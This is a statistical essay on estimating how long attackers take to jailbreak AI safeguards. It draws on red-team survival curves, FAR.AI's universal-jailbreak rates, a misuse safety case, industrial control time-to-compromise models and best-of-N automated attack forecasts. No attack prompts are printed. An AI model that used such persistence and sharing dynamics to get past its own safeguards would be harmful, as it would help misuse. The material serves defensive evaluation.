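The 31% limit in the no-break variant applies to new attackers from the same population as the eight testers. The 95% confidence accounts for chance in the selection of those eight, but not for differences between that population and the system's real attackers. If the eight were junior contractors and the real attackers are specialists, testing 80 more junior contractors would narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to the specialists' success rate.

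Real attackers may differ from a red team in how many they are, how much they share methods, how skilled they are, and when they attack. Arithmetic can correct for the number of attackers and, roughly, for shared methods, but correcting for skill and timing requires evidence from outside the test.

### The fastest of many attackers

S(t) describes one attacker. A defender usually faces several and may lose as soon as one of them succeeds. If *m* attackers start together and work independently, the system is still unbroken after each has spent effort *t* only if all of them have failed. The probability of this is

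S(t)^m

In the eight-attacker example, two had succeeded by hour 11, so the estimated chance per attacker is 25%. With ten attackers, the chance of at least one break by then is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. The 25% estimate has an exact 95% interval from 3% to 65%, so the chance for ten attackers could be anywhere from 28% to almost 100%.

By the same arithmetic, a red team's failure to break a system is less reassuring when many attackers will try. The no-break variant can't rule out a 31% chance that each attacker succeeds within 40 hours. At that rate, at least one of ten attackers would succeed 98% of the time.

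With more attackers, the time to the first success depends on a part of the curve that a small test can't show. Ten attackers have an even chance of at least one success by the time a single attacker would have a 6.7% chance. With 1,000 attackers, that single-attacker chance falls to 0.07%. Gray Swan (2026) reports a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. If each of them had a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking a system in an afternoon, there would be a 90% chance that at least one would succeed. Eight testers with the same chance would almost certainly all fail.

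The formula overestimates the chance of a break if the attackers are not independent. Ten people who follow the same guide in the same way are little more likely to break the system than one person, so the chance of a break by hour 11 would stay near 25%.

Attackers can also choose among systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that someone who is refused by one model will probably try several others. An attacker who only wants the harmful answer therefore needs only as much effort as it takes to break the weakest available model. This matters less to the owner of a military system, whose enemy wants to break that particular system.

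### Testers who share methods

Red-teamers who trained together or exchange notes tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose *n* testers work in teams of *k*, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two members of the same team. It is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If the teams are independent of each other, the variance of the measured success rate is 1 + (k − 1)r times what it would be for *n* independent testers. The *effective sample size* is therefore

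n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Twelve testers in three teams of four count as 12/2.5 = 4.8, or about five, independent testers when *r* = 0.5. They count as about nine when *r* = 0.1, and as three, one per team, when *r* = 1.

If the eight attackers in the no-break variant were two teams of four with *r* = 0.5, they would count as 3.2 independent attackers. The upper limit on the share of attackers who succeed within 40 hours would then rise from 31% to about 61%. The second figure is approximate because the effective sample size describes the variance of an average, not the chance that everyone fails.

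Two or three teams are too few to estimate *r* reliably, so testers should calculate the limit for several values of *r*. They can also record which methods each person tried and measure the overlap, even when every attempt fails, although overlap in methods is not the same as correlation in results. Timm and colleagues' correction for near-duplicate attack patterns uses the same formula, but replaces *r* with the overlap in building blocks and treats all the patterns as one team.

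A team of any size counts for at most 1/r independent testers. One person produced all 500 of FAR.AI's expert patterns. If the correlation between them were only 0.1, they would count as about ten independent patterns for judging what experts in general could do. Another 500 by the same person would add almost nothing, while 500 by a second expert would double the effective number.

### Skill, method and access

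FAR.AI's tests show how much an attacker's skill can matter, because the random and expert patterns came from the same toolkit and faced the same models. The table gives the share of patterns that were universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Random patterns | Expert patterns | Expert rate ÷ random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 26 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | 12 |

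An attacker who picks patterns at random needs about 56 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak on Gemini, while one who picks from the expert's patterns needs about two. A time-to-break estimate based on unskilled attackers could therefore be more than ten times too high for skilled ones. In its announcement, FAR.AI calls its headline costs optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort.

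The expert's patterns were also more likely to work in several domains. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave says this is because people are still better than automated search at recognising an approach that will generalise.

Even the expert's patterns did not adapt to the target, and attacks that do adapt have beaten defences that had passed static tests. According to the notes to Gleave's interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If that is right, a red team of experts with 40 hours each would usually report no breaks, even though they could succeed with more time.

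Access matters as well as skill. A red team often works through ordinary users' interface, whereas an enemy who captures a system can take it apart. Davies reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. According to Gleave, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. These figures compare different models, not the same model under two kinds of access, so the factor of 15 should not be used to convert break times from one kind of access to the other. A buyer worried about capture should give the testers the system itself.

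### When an estimate should lapse

FAR.AI ran its first round of tests in the week of June 29, 2026, on the latest models from four companies. By the second round, two weeks later, three of the four had newer models. No single adjustment to the old results would have predicted the new ones, because the changes went in different directions. In biology, the number of universal expert patterns fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

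An estimate can also go out of date while the system stays the same. If new AI tools let attackers work twice as fast, every time on the survival curve halves. In the eight-attacker example, the time by which 25% succeed would fall from 11 hours to 5.5, and the estimated mean from 53 hours to 26.5. Attackers do seem to be improving. iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, has warned that their methods are becoming more sophisticated.

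A published break has a more sudden effect. Suppose the attacker who succeeded at hour 4 had posted the method online. The other seven, including the four who never succeeded in the test, could have copied it and succeeded almost immediately. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The system scores how easy a jailbreak is to find, from zero to three. A zero requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure to find, while anyone can look up a three, so publication can move a jailbreak from zero to three overnight.

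Patching the published method may not restore the original time-to-break. Timm and colleagues expect companies to block widely shared prompts word for word, but they found public methods useful for ideas to adapt. Later attackers therefore start with a hint that the original eight did not have. The patch may also come late or never. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. If the finder keeps a break secret, the defender has no reason to patch anything.

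A time-to-break can remain accurate after the jailbreak it measures has stopped being useful to attackers. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. Before then, the jailbreak would have been valuable to an attacker if no other tool could find the flaw. Now every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak gives the attacker nothing new.

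*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". An estimate of time-to-break needs similar limits. It should be reported with the version tested, the kind of attacker, the access they had and the date. It should lapse if the system or its safeguards change, if anyone reports a break, or if attackers gain a new tool or a new kind of access.

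The estimate should also have an expiry date, because the defender won't notice every change. The safety margin can help set that date. Suppose attackers double their speed every year, which is an invented rate. If the requirement is 20 hours, an estimate of 40 hours would fall to the requirement in a year, and an estimate of 25 hours in about four months.

### From red-team hours to real misuse

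Gray Swan's crowd and FAR.AI's expert both show why a red-team result has to be translated before it can be used to estimate harm. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out one way to do this for an imaginary AI developer. They consider a novice attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who works for more than two weeks on a project to cause large-scale harm.

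The red team receives a set of harmful requests representing what such a novice would need to ask. Each tester's result is a curve of the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer instead adds a time penalty whenever a real user would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

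The developer combines the curves into E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. If a novice with an unguarded model makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so the chances of success are related by

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In an invented example, a novice who makes five requests a day needs 20 days to make 100 requests. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to get equally far. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 50, the safeguards stop four-fifths of those who would otherwise have got that far. The full model averages the chance of success over how long novices persist, then multiplies by the expected number of projects and the damage from each success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the AI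 model gives the risk that the AI model adds.

This calculation would soon be wrong if it relied only on a test before release, because many more people can look for universal jailbreaks and share them after release. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release, with months to search and a budget to buy jailbreaks on the black market. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed an agreed threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

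To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices still need time to finish their projects. The safety case can still hold after a jailbreak if the developer notices it and responds in time. They acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary.

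The argument relies heavily on the testers being more capable on average than the attackers, with at least the same resources and a strong incentive to succeed. This is plausible when the attacker is a lone novice, and FAR.AI's results suggest that an expert red team could have a large advantage. A military buyer whose enemy employs specialists can't assume that its testers are more capable. It would need testers as good as the specialists, or evidence of how much faster the specialists would break the system than its testers would.

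The requests also have to be representative, which is difficult when there are many routes to the same harm. Another assumption is that misuse projects are independent. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many novices start or when they start. That seems doubtful, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. The risk might then cross the threshold in less than three months.

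The method suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle faster harms, for which a month's delay would be too long. They also call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and much of the evidence in their example is expert judgement.

### Whether a biased test can still rank systems

An unrepresentative red team can still show which of two systems is stronger if real attackers are faster than the testers by about the same factor on both. Suppose the testers' mean times are 53 and 106 hours. If the attackers are specialists who are five times as fast on both systems, their means are 10.6 and 21.2 hours, and the order is the same. The order reverses only if the specialists' advantage is more than twice as large on the second system as on the first.

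FAR.AI's results allow a rough check. Universal jailbreaks were 3.5 times as common on Grok as on Gemini among random patterns, but only 1.7 times as common among expert ones. The expert's relative gain was larger on Gemini, partly because Grok's rate was already high and can't exceed 100%. Grok still had the higher rate because the original gap was large. If the random search had found universal jailbreaks only 1.5 times as often on Grok, the same relative gains would have given Gemini the higher rate among expert patterns.

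The random and expert patterns also revealed largely the same weak points. Across the two models and five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. But both sets of patterns used the same building blocks, so this result is weaker evidence about attackers who use different methods.

A ranking is least reliable when one system's developers have prepared for the kind of test being used. F5's *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* describes a study of guard models, which screen requests for harmful content. Qwen3Guard-8B was about 91% accurate on public benchmarks but only 33.8% accurate on new adversarial prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 56% accurate on the benchmarks, but its accuracy fell modestly on the new prompts, so it probably did better on them than Qwen3Guard. A buyer who relied on the public benchmarks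 would have chosen the model that was easier for a new attacker to fool.

Rankings also depend on what the test counts. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that FAR.AI's results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. This is a fair objection to using the number of jailbreaks as a measure of harm, but differences in severity explain little of the gap between a model with hundreds of universal jailbreaks and one with none under the same test.

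Even a correct ranking may not settle whether to use a system. If specialists need 21.2 hours on average to break the stronger system in the earlier example, and the hazard is constant, one specialist with 48 hours would still have about a 90% chance of breaking it.

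## Time-to-compromise models from industrial control security

A buyer that can't find testers as skilled as its enemies might try to calculate time-to-break instead of measuring it. Engineers who protect industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids, waterworks and factories, have tried this since 2005. They define time-to-compromise as the expected time an attacker needs to gain a given privilege on one component of a system. The calculation requires only a count of the component's known flaws and an assumption about the attacker's skill.

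Most of these calculations derive from a model that McQueen, Boyer and colleagues developed at Idaho National Laboratory and described in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005). In April 2005, their team had to estimate how much a set of security improvements had reduced the risk to a control system. The tests were already over, and nobody had recorded how long attacks took.

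### Three ways to compromise a component

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is a program or technique that uses it. The model covers three situations. The attacker may already have an exploit for one of the component's known vulnerabilities. If not, the attacker has to find or write one. If none of the known vulnerabilities is usable, the attacker has to discover a new vulnerability or wait for one.

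The chance that the attacker already has a suitable exploit is

P₁ = 1 − e^(−Vm/k)

where *V* is the number of known vulnerabilities on the component, *m* is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and *k* is the number of known vulnerabilities in the world, which the model sets at 9,447. The formula assumes that exploits are spread evenly over all known vulnerabilities. Take a component with ten known vulnerabilities and a "beginner", the second-lowest of the model's four skill levels, who has 150 exploits. P₁ is then 1 − e^(−1,500/9,447), or about 0.15, and the compromise takes one working day.

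An attacker without a suitable exploit picks known vulnerabilities in random order and spends 5.8 days on each until one works. A beginner can use 30% of vulnerabilities, which is three of the ten here. The chance of success on the first try is 3/10, on the second 7/10 × 3/9, and so on. If *A* is the number of usable vulnerabilities, the expected number of tries comes to

(V + 1) / (A + 1) = 11/4 = 2.75

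In the original paper, this is a long sum that simplifies to the expression above when *A* is a whole number. At 5.8 days per try, the expected time t₂ is 16 days.

Waiting for a new vulnerability takes much longer:

t₃ = (V/A − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 = 92 days

A new vulnerability appears every 30.42 days on average, and a beginner needs 3.33 of them before one is usable. The model subtracts half an interval because the attacker starts, on average, midway between two discoveries, and adds 5.8 days for making the exploit.

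The chance that none of the known vulnerabilities is usable is u = (1 − A/V)^V, or 0.7^10, which is about 0.03. The model then weights each time by the probability of its situation:

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

| Situation | Probability | Days | Contribution in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit at hand | 0.147 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Exploit to find or write | 0.829 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| New vulnerability needed | 0.024 | 92.0 | 2.2 |
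| Total | 1 | | 15.6 |

Two steps in this calculation contradict each other. The expected number of tries assumes that exactly three of the ten vulnerabilities are usable, in which case the attacker always succeeds by the eighth try, but *u* includes a 3% chance that none is usable. Subtracting half an interval is also inconsistent with the model's assumption that new vulnerabilities appear at a constant rate. Under that assumption, the expected wait is the same whenever the attacker starts, so nothing should be subtracted. Without the subtraction, the beginner's wait would be 107 days instead of 92. This hardly changes the total of 15.6 days, but when a component has no known vulnerabilities, it raises an expert's time from 21 days to 36.

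### Where the constants come from

The estimate of one working day when an exploit is at hand draws on the security writer Fred Cohen's remark that preparing a serious attack takes a few days, and on the student experiments at Chalmers, in which a compromise took a team of two about four hours. McQueen and colleagues weren't sure whether this meant four hours in total or four hours each. They chose eight hours "somewhat arbitrarily", because it was closer to Cohen's remark.

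The 5.8-day figure comes from a September 2004 report by the security company Symantec. It is the average time between the announcement of a vulnerability and the appearance of exploit code for it. This calendar time depends on everyone in the world who was working on the problem, but the model uses it as the time one attacker needs for one try. The model also uses 5.8 days for tries that fail.

The figure of 30.42 days rests on research by Eric Rescorla, who could not reject the hypothesis that people find vulnerabilities in certain operating systems at a constant rate. It is a twelfth of a year, which amounts to one new vulnerability a month. The total of 9,447 was the number of distinct vulnerabilities in ICAT, a public database.

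In the model, a novice has 50 exploits because the website of Metasploit, a security testing tool, offered 50 that were trivial to use. McQueen and colleagues assumed that the number grows exponentially with skill and chose 150, 250 and 450 for the higher levels, though these don't grow exponentially. They say they had not validated this.

The share of vulnerabilities that each kind of attacker can use has the most influence on the beginner's result, but it rests on some of the weakest evidence. One expert on the team read 20 vulnerabilities and judged that a novice could exploit three of them, a beginner six, an intermediate attacker 11 and an expert all 20. Even if every judgement was right, six out of 20 has an exact 95% interval from 12% to 54%. Putting those two values into the formula and changing nothing else gives times from about 9 to about 75 days for the component in the example.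 This uncertainty alone gives the 15.6-day estimate a margin of error comparable to that of a red-team test with four breaks.

### Fewer vulnerabilities, little more time

The laboratory applied the model to a small control system called CS60, which had eight types of component on a local network. A scanner found 154 serious weaknesses in the original version and 21 in the improved one, a reduction of 86%. But attackers don't need to pass through every component. The quickest route to the equipment led through one server, where the number of vulnerabilities had fallen only from 19 to 11. The table gives the model's estimates for that server, in days:

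| Attacker | Original | Improved | No known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

McQueen and colleagues report that the time rose by only 13% to 30%, depending on skill, but in the table it rises by 15% to 43%. Their percentages match one minus the ratio of the old time to the new, which is how they later defined the reduction in risk. The formula and its published constants closely reproduce the other three rows of the table but not the novice's, for which they give about 34 days before the improvements and 51 after.

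Regardless of these details, the main lesson is that removing flaws from components an attacker can avoid does little to slow the attacker. But the modest gain on the server itself is partly due to the shape of the formula. An expert can use every vulnerability, so as long as one is known, the expert's time lies between 1 and 5.8 days. Removing all but one would raise it to 5.6 days and removing the last would raise it to 21, so in the model most of the benefit comes from the final repair.

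Compromising the server is only one stage of an attack. In *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006) drew the stages as a graph and added the times along the quickest path. An expert who wants to control the equipment needs one day to survey the system, 2.9 days to compromise the server and two days to turn that access into control, 5.9 days in total. The improvements raise this to 6.8 days. For a beginner, the last stage alone takes 60 days, so the improvements make almost no difference. Across skill levels, the improvements reduced the estimated risk by 3% to 14% for this kind of attack and by 11% to 29% for one that only shuts the system down. The team again chose the times for surveying and for causing damage somewhat arbitrarily.

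These percentages assume that risk is inversely proportional to time-to-compromise. That is roughly true for an attacker who has much less time than the attack requires, but not for one who has much more. If the hazard is constant, an expert with 30 days has a 99.4% chance of succeeding when the mean time-to-compromise is 5.9 days and a 98.8% chance when it is 6.8 days, so the risk falls by less than 1% rather than by 13%.

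### What later versions changed

Leversage and Byres (2008), in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*, divided the system into zones and used a predator model from biology to work out which routes an attacker would take through them. They produced intervals instead of single times. According to a later review, *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, 2022), the method also accounts for how often the owner reviews the access rules. It replaces the share of usable vulnerabilities with a skill indicator and uses the average number of vulnerabilities per machine in a zone. Averaging makes large systems manageable, but it can hide a badly exposed machine among several secure ones.

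The original model used four fixed skill levels and counted vulnerabilities without considering how hard each was to exploit. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) treats skill as a continuous quantity that follows a beta distribution, so the result can average over a population of attackers. It also adds data from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way of rating vulnerabilities, and corrects mathematical errors in the original. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt note that one of these errors concerned the number of tries, and that the new metric gives separate times for attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and for running the attacker's own code. *Risk Management System Prototype based on an Extended Time-To-Compromise (TTC) Metric* (Mantel, 2018) describes software built around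 the new metric that keeps a permanent record of a company's systems, so the estimate changes whenever somebody publishes a new vulnerability.

Zieger and colleagues say their predictions are more realistic than the original ones. They base this claim on a vulnerability database that a national computer emergency team uses. Such a database can improve the model's inputs, but it is weak evidence that the predictions are realistic unless it also records how long real attackers took.

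Another later estimator, *A Model-Based Time-to-Compromise Estimator to Assess the Security Posture of Vulnerable Networks*, runs the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs to show how uncertain the answer is. This improves on a single number, but the spread can only be as realistic as the input ranges the analyst chose.

Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt kept the three situations and replaced most of the constants with data about control systems. Their version uses 2,740 vulnerabilities in such systems instead of 9,447 in all kinds of software. It takes the number of available exploits from searches of Metasploit, and the share of usable vulnerabilities from CVSS ratings of 1,916 of them. In their model, writing an exploit takes an expert 6 days and a novice 37, the two ends of a range that RAND researchers reported in 2017.

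The results depend heavily on the attacker's skill. The estimated time to gain access to an operator's control screen ranges from 5 days for an expert to 3,594 days, almost ten years, for a novice. The novice spends most of that time waiting for a usable vulnerability, because new vulnerabilities of this type had appeared every 322 days on average, and the model assumes that a novice can use only one in 20.

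In a follow-up, *Estimating Time-To-Compromise for Industrial Control System Attack Techniques Through Vulnerability Data*, Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2023) linked the method to a public catalogue of attack techniques. The inputs can be fragile. The estimated time for a novice to extract information from a protection system was 37 days, compared with 5,739 days to gain access to the same kind of system. The database held only four relevant vulnerabilities, all published on the same date, so the average interval between them was zero and the model treated new ones as arriving continuously. With a more typical interval of 14 days, the 37-day estimate rises to 258 days.

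An expert needs 6 days for every combination of equipment and weakness in the 2023 results. This follows from the model's assumption that experts can use any known vulnerability and write an exploit in 6 days, which keeps the estimate near 6 days whatever the equipment.

### How far anyone has checked the answers

None of these times comes with a direct test against real attacks. McQueen and colleagues wrote that they had not validated theirs and were planning experiments to do so. The closest thing to a check is in the 2022 version. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt ranked six attacks on power substations by estimated time and compared the order with success frequencies that another group had calculated, since attacks that succeed more often should generally take less time.

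The agreement was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.43 between the two orders. Two random orders of six items agree at least that well about a fifth of the time. The attack that came third for frequency of success had the longest estimated time. The comparison figures came from a model, not from observed attacks, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that two models rank these attacks the same way. Comparing rankings also can't show whether the estimated number of days is right.

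The 2023 follow-up mentions a survey in which most ethical hackers said they could break into a system within one to five hours of finding a weakness, which is far less than 6 days. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt point out that the survey wasn't about control systems and that the two time scales may not be comparable. They left interviews with control-system experts to future work.

Researchers at the laboratory that built the original model had already lost confidence in this approach. Boyer and McQueen (2007) write in *Ideal Based Cyber Security Technical Metrics for Control Systems* that their earlier methods need "simplifying assumptions that are not valid in general". They conclude that nobody can yet credibly estimate the risk to a real control system, because the systems are very complex and the adversary is intelligent and unpredictable. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2008) repeat this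 judgement in *Measurable Control System Security through Ideal Driven Technical Metrics*.

They turned to things that an owner can measure directly, such as the number of days that known vulnerabilities stay open. One of the new measures is still a time-to-break, but it covers only the shortest time a password-cracking tool needs to break into any account on the system, which the owner can measure by running the tool. They no longer claimed to know how long an attacker would take to compromise the system as a whole.

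Their doubts should carry some weight, since they knew the model's constants better than anyone, but a modelled time can still be useful. As with results from a biased red team, comparing the modelled times for two versions of one system is safer than trusting either number of days.

### Why AI models don't fit the formula

The formula starts from *V*, the number of known vulnerabilities on a component. This count is crude but meaningful for ordinary software, because each entry in a public database describes a specific flaw in specific versions of a product, and a patch usually removes that flaw.

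There is no agreed way to count the flaws in a machine-learning model. The clean result for the strongest models on FAR.AI's leaderboard was still consistent with 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the combinations the toolkit could produce. These could count as 300,000 vulnerabilities, as 23 if each core strategy counts once, or as one if they all reflect the model's tendency to follow instructions it should refuse. With *k* at 9,447 and a beginner's 150 exploits, P₁ is 2% for one vulnerability, 31% for 23 and practically 100% for 300,000. The estimate would therefore depend mainly on how the analyst defines a vulnerability.

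The other parts of the formula have similar problems. A software exploit that works on one unpatched machine will usually work on another with the same version and settings, but a jailbreak may succeed on some tries and fail on others against the same model. Retraining a model can remove many weaknesses at once and create new ones, so we can't account for a repair by subtracting one from the old count. The 5.8 days and the skill levels describe people who write exploits for conventional software, and we have no reason to expect the same numbers for people who attack AI models.

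The division into three situations could be kept without the constants. Someone attacking an AI model may also have a working method at hand, adapt a known one, or need a new one. Testers could measure how often each happens and how long it takes. The original formula also works as well as it ever did for the conventional software around the model, such as the server it runs on. This matters to a military buyer because an enemy who breaks into the server may not need to defeat the model's safeguards.

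### Combining a modelled time with a small test

An analyst who has both a modelled time and the results of the eight-attacker example can combine them using Bayesian statistics. The analyst describes what they believed about the hazard before the test as a probability distribution, called the *prior*, and then updates it with the test results.

For a constant hazard λ, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

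λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

A test with *d* breaks in an exposure of *E* hours has a likelihood of λ^d e^(−Eλ). Multiplying this by the gamma prior gives another gamma distribution, with *a* + *d* in place of *a* and *b* + *E* in place of *b*. The prior therefore works like an earlier test with *a* breaks in *b* hours, and updating it only requires addition.

The modelled time for the component with ten vulnerabilities was 15.6 days, or about 125 hours at eight hours a day. This conversion may overstate the attacker's working time, because much of the 15.6 days is calendar time in which the attacker may do little work. The example also assumes that the component and the attackers are the same in the model and in the test. The analyst might give the modelled time the weight of a single observed break, so that *a* = 1 and *b* = 125. This prior is vague, with a 95% range for the mean time-to-break of 34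 to almost 5,000 hours.

In the original example there were four breaks in 212 hours. Adding the prior gives five breaks in 337 hours, so the estimate becomes

337 / 5 = 67 hours

instead of 53. The 95% interval is 33 to 208 hours, compared with 21 to 195 without the prior. (The 67 hours are one divided by the average hazard. Averaging the mean time-to-break itself over the updated distribution would give 84.)

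In the no-break variant, the updated distribution has *a* = 1 and *b* = 445. The lower limit on the mean time-to-break rises from 107 hours to

445 / 3.0 = 149 hours

An analyst who accepts the prior can be 95% sure that the mean exceeds 149 hours. The 95% confidence behind the 107 hours is not a probability about the mean.

A prior "worth one break" improves the result of a test with no breaks because the ordinary limit of 107 hours is already what a gamma prior with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 would give. Compared with that prior, the modelled time adds 125 hours and no further breaks. This has the same effect as three more attackers who each worked for about 42 hours and failed.

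This gives a lot of weight to a calculation that nobody has validated. The uncertainty in the beginner's share of usable vulnerabilities allowed for times from 9 to 75 days, or 72 to 600 hours. If a time in that range still counts as one break, the limit could be from 131 to 307 hours, and at the upper end the model contributes more hours than the red team did.

Giving the model less weight can make the result less cautious. A prior with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 62.5 has the same average hazard and half the weight, but raises the limit from 149 to 199 hours. When *a* is below 1, the gamma distribution puts a lot of probability on hazards close to zero, and a test without breaks is no evidence against them.

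### When nobody can defend the prior

Few people can honestly say that their beliefs about a system follow the gamma distribution above, with *a* = 1. They may be able to defend one statement it implies, such as a 63% chance that the mean time-to-break is at least 125 hours. Many other priors imply the same statement but can lead to very different conclusions.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* deals with this by using the least favourable of them. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed the method for software whose failure could be dangerous, where a long test without failures raises the same question. The analyst states only what they can defend, then finds the prior that is consistent with that statement but gives the least support to the claim they want to make.

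For a test without breaks, the worst prior has a simple form. Suppose the analyst believes with probability θ that the mean is at least *M* hours, and wants to claim that it is at least *c* hours, where *c* is smaller than *M*. The worst case puts all of the favourable probability on a mean of exactly *M*, because a stronger system would explain the clean test even better. It puts all the rest just below *c*, where the claim is false but the system is as likely as possible to have survived the test. After an exposure of *E* hours, the probability that the claim is true is at least

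θe^(−E/M) / (θe^(−E/M) + (1 − θ)e^(−E/c))

With θ = 0.63, *M* = 125 and *E* = 320, this reaches 95% when *c* is 64 hours. The table compares the limits for the no-break variant:

| What the analyst assumes before the test | Lower limit on the mean time-to-break |
|---|---|
| No prior (95% confidence) | 107 hours |
| The whole gamma prior | 149 hours |
| Only a 63% chance that the mean is at least 125 hours | 64 hours |
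| Only a 90% chance that the mean is at least 125 hours | 97 hours |

More than half of the 149 hours therefore depended on the shape of the gamma distribution, which the analyst chose for convenience. The conservative limits are also below 107 hours, but anyone who accepts the one statement can treat the 95% attached to each limit as a probability that the system is at least as strong as that limit.

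An analyst who starts with only a statement about 125 hours can never use this method to support a claim above 125 hours, even after 10,000 hours without a break. This is because the worst prior would put the favourable probability at exactly 125 hours, where the stronger claim is false. Anyone who needs to claim 500 hours therefore needs a defensible belief about 500 hours before the test starts.

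A single break is harder to handle, because the worst prior can put all the favourable probability on a system that never breaks. The break rules out that system and leaves no support for the claim. To prevent this, the analyst needs a second statement, such as a limit on how strong the system could be. In the original example, which has four breaks, it is simpler to report the interval of 21 to 195 hours and give the modelled time separately.

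## Extrapolating from short runs of automated attacks

The eight attackers in the example can supply at most eight break times, and none of them can start over unaffected by their first attempt. A program that attacks an AI model can repeat the same attack thousands of times from the same starting point, at a small cost per try. Testers can then measure how the chance of a break varies across harmful requests and use a short run to forecast the result of a longer one.

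### Many tries, one kind of attacker

Repeating an automated attack gives a precise result only for that attack. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three automated attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. With up to 1,000 tries per request, ADV-LLM obtained harmful answers to 75% of 159 requests, while Jailbreak-R1 obtained them for practically all. A tester who had only ADV-LLM could have made 159,000 tries and concluded that a quarter of the requests were hard to break.

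The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. A third attack, text augmentation, did worse than ADV-LLM on a single try, but had overtaken it by the 15th and succeeded on 93% of requests within 1,000. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, found that methods differ greatly in how much they depend on extra turns and retries. As with FAR.AI's single expert, testers therefore learn more about other attackers from a second attack program than from another thousand tries with the first.

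### From 100 tries to 1,000

Feng and colleagues forecast how many requests an attack will break in *N* tries per request when the tester can run only *n*. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance, θ, of breaking on any one try. A request with a θ of 5% is almost certain to break within 100 tries, while one with a θ of 0.1% has only about a 10% chance.

Nobody knows the individual values of θ, so the method assumes that they follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Averaging the chance of *N* failures, (1 − θ)^N, over this distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken. For large *N*, this is approximately

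S(N) = c × N^(−α)

where *c* depends on α and β. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor, 10^(−α). The larger α is, the more an attacker gains from persistence. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite at one point, which contradicts their own formula.)

The analyst estimates α and β from the number of successes on each request. A request with no successes in 100 tries stays in the calculation, as evidence that its θ is low but not necessarily zero. The forecast then starts from the share still unbroken after *n* tries:

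S(N) = S(n) × (n/N)^α

For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, about 37% of requests were unbroken after 100 tries, and the fitted α was 0.16. Going from 100 tries to 1,000 multiplies the 37% by 10^(−0.16), or 0.69, which leaves about 25% unbroken. The published forecast, averaged over five runs, was that 74.3% would break. Feng and colleagues made 10,000 tries on every request to get the actual figure, which was 75.2%.

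A constant hazard would have been badly wrong here. With α at 0.16 and β at 0.44, the first try on a request succeeds 27% of the time on average, and at that rate nearly every request would break within 20 tries. In the beta model, the chance that the next try succeeds on a request that has already survived *N* tries is

α / (α + β + N)

which is only 0.16% after 100 tries. This is frailty again, with requests in place of attackers.

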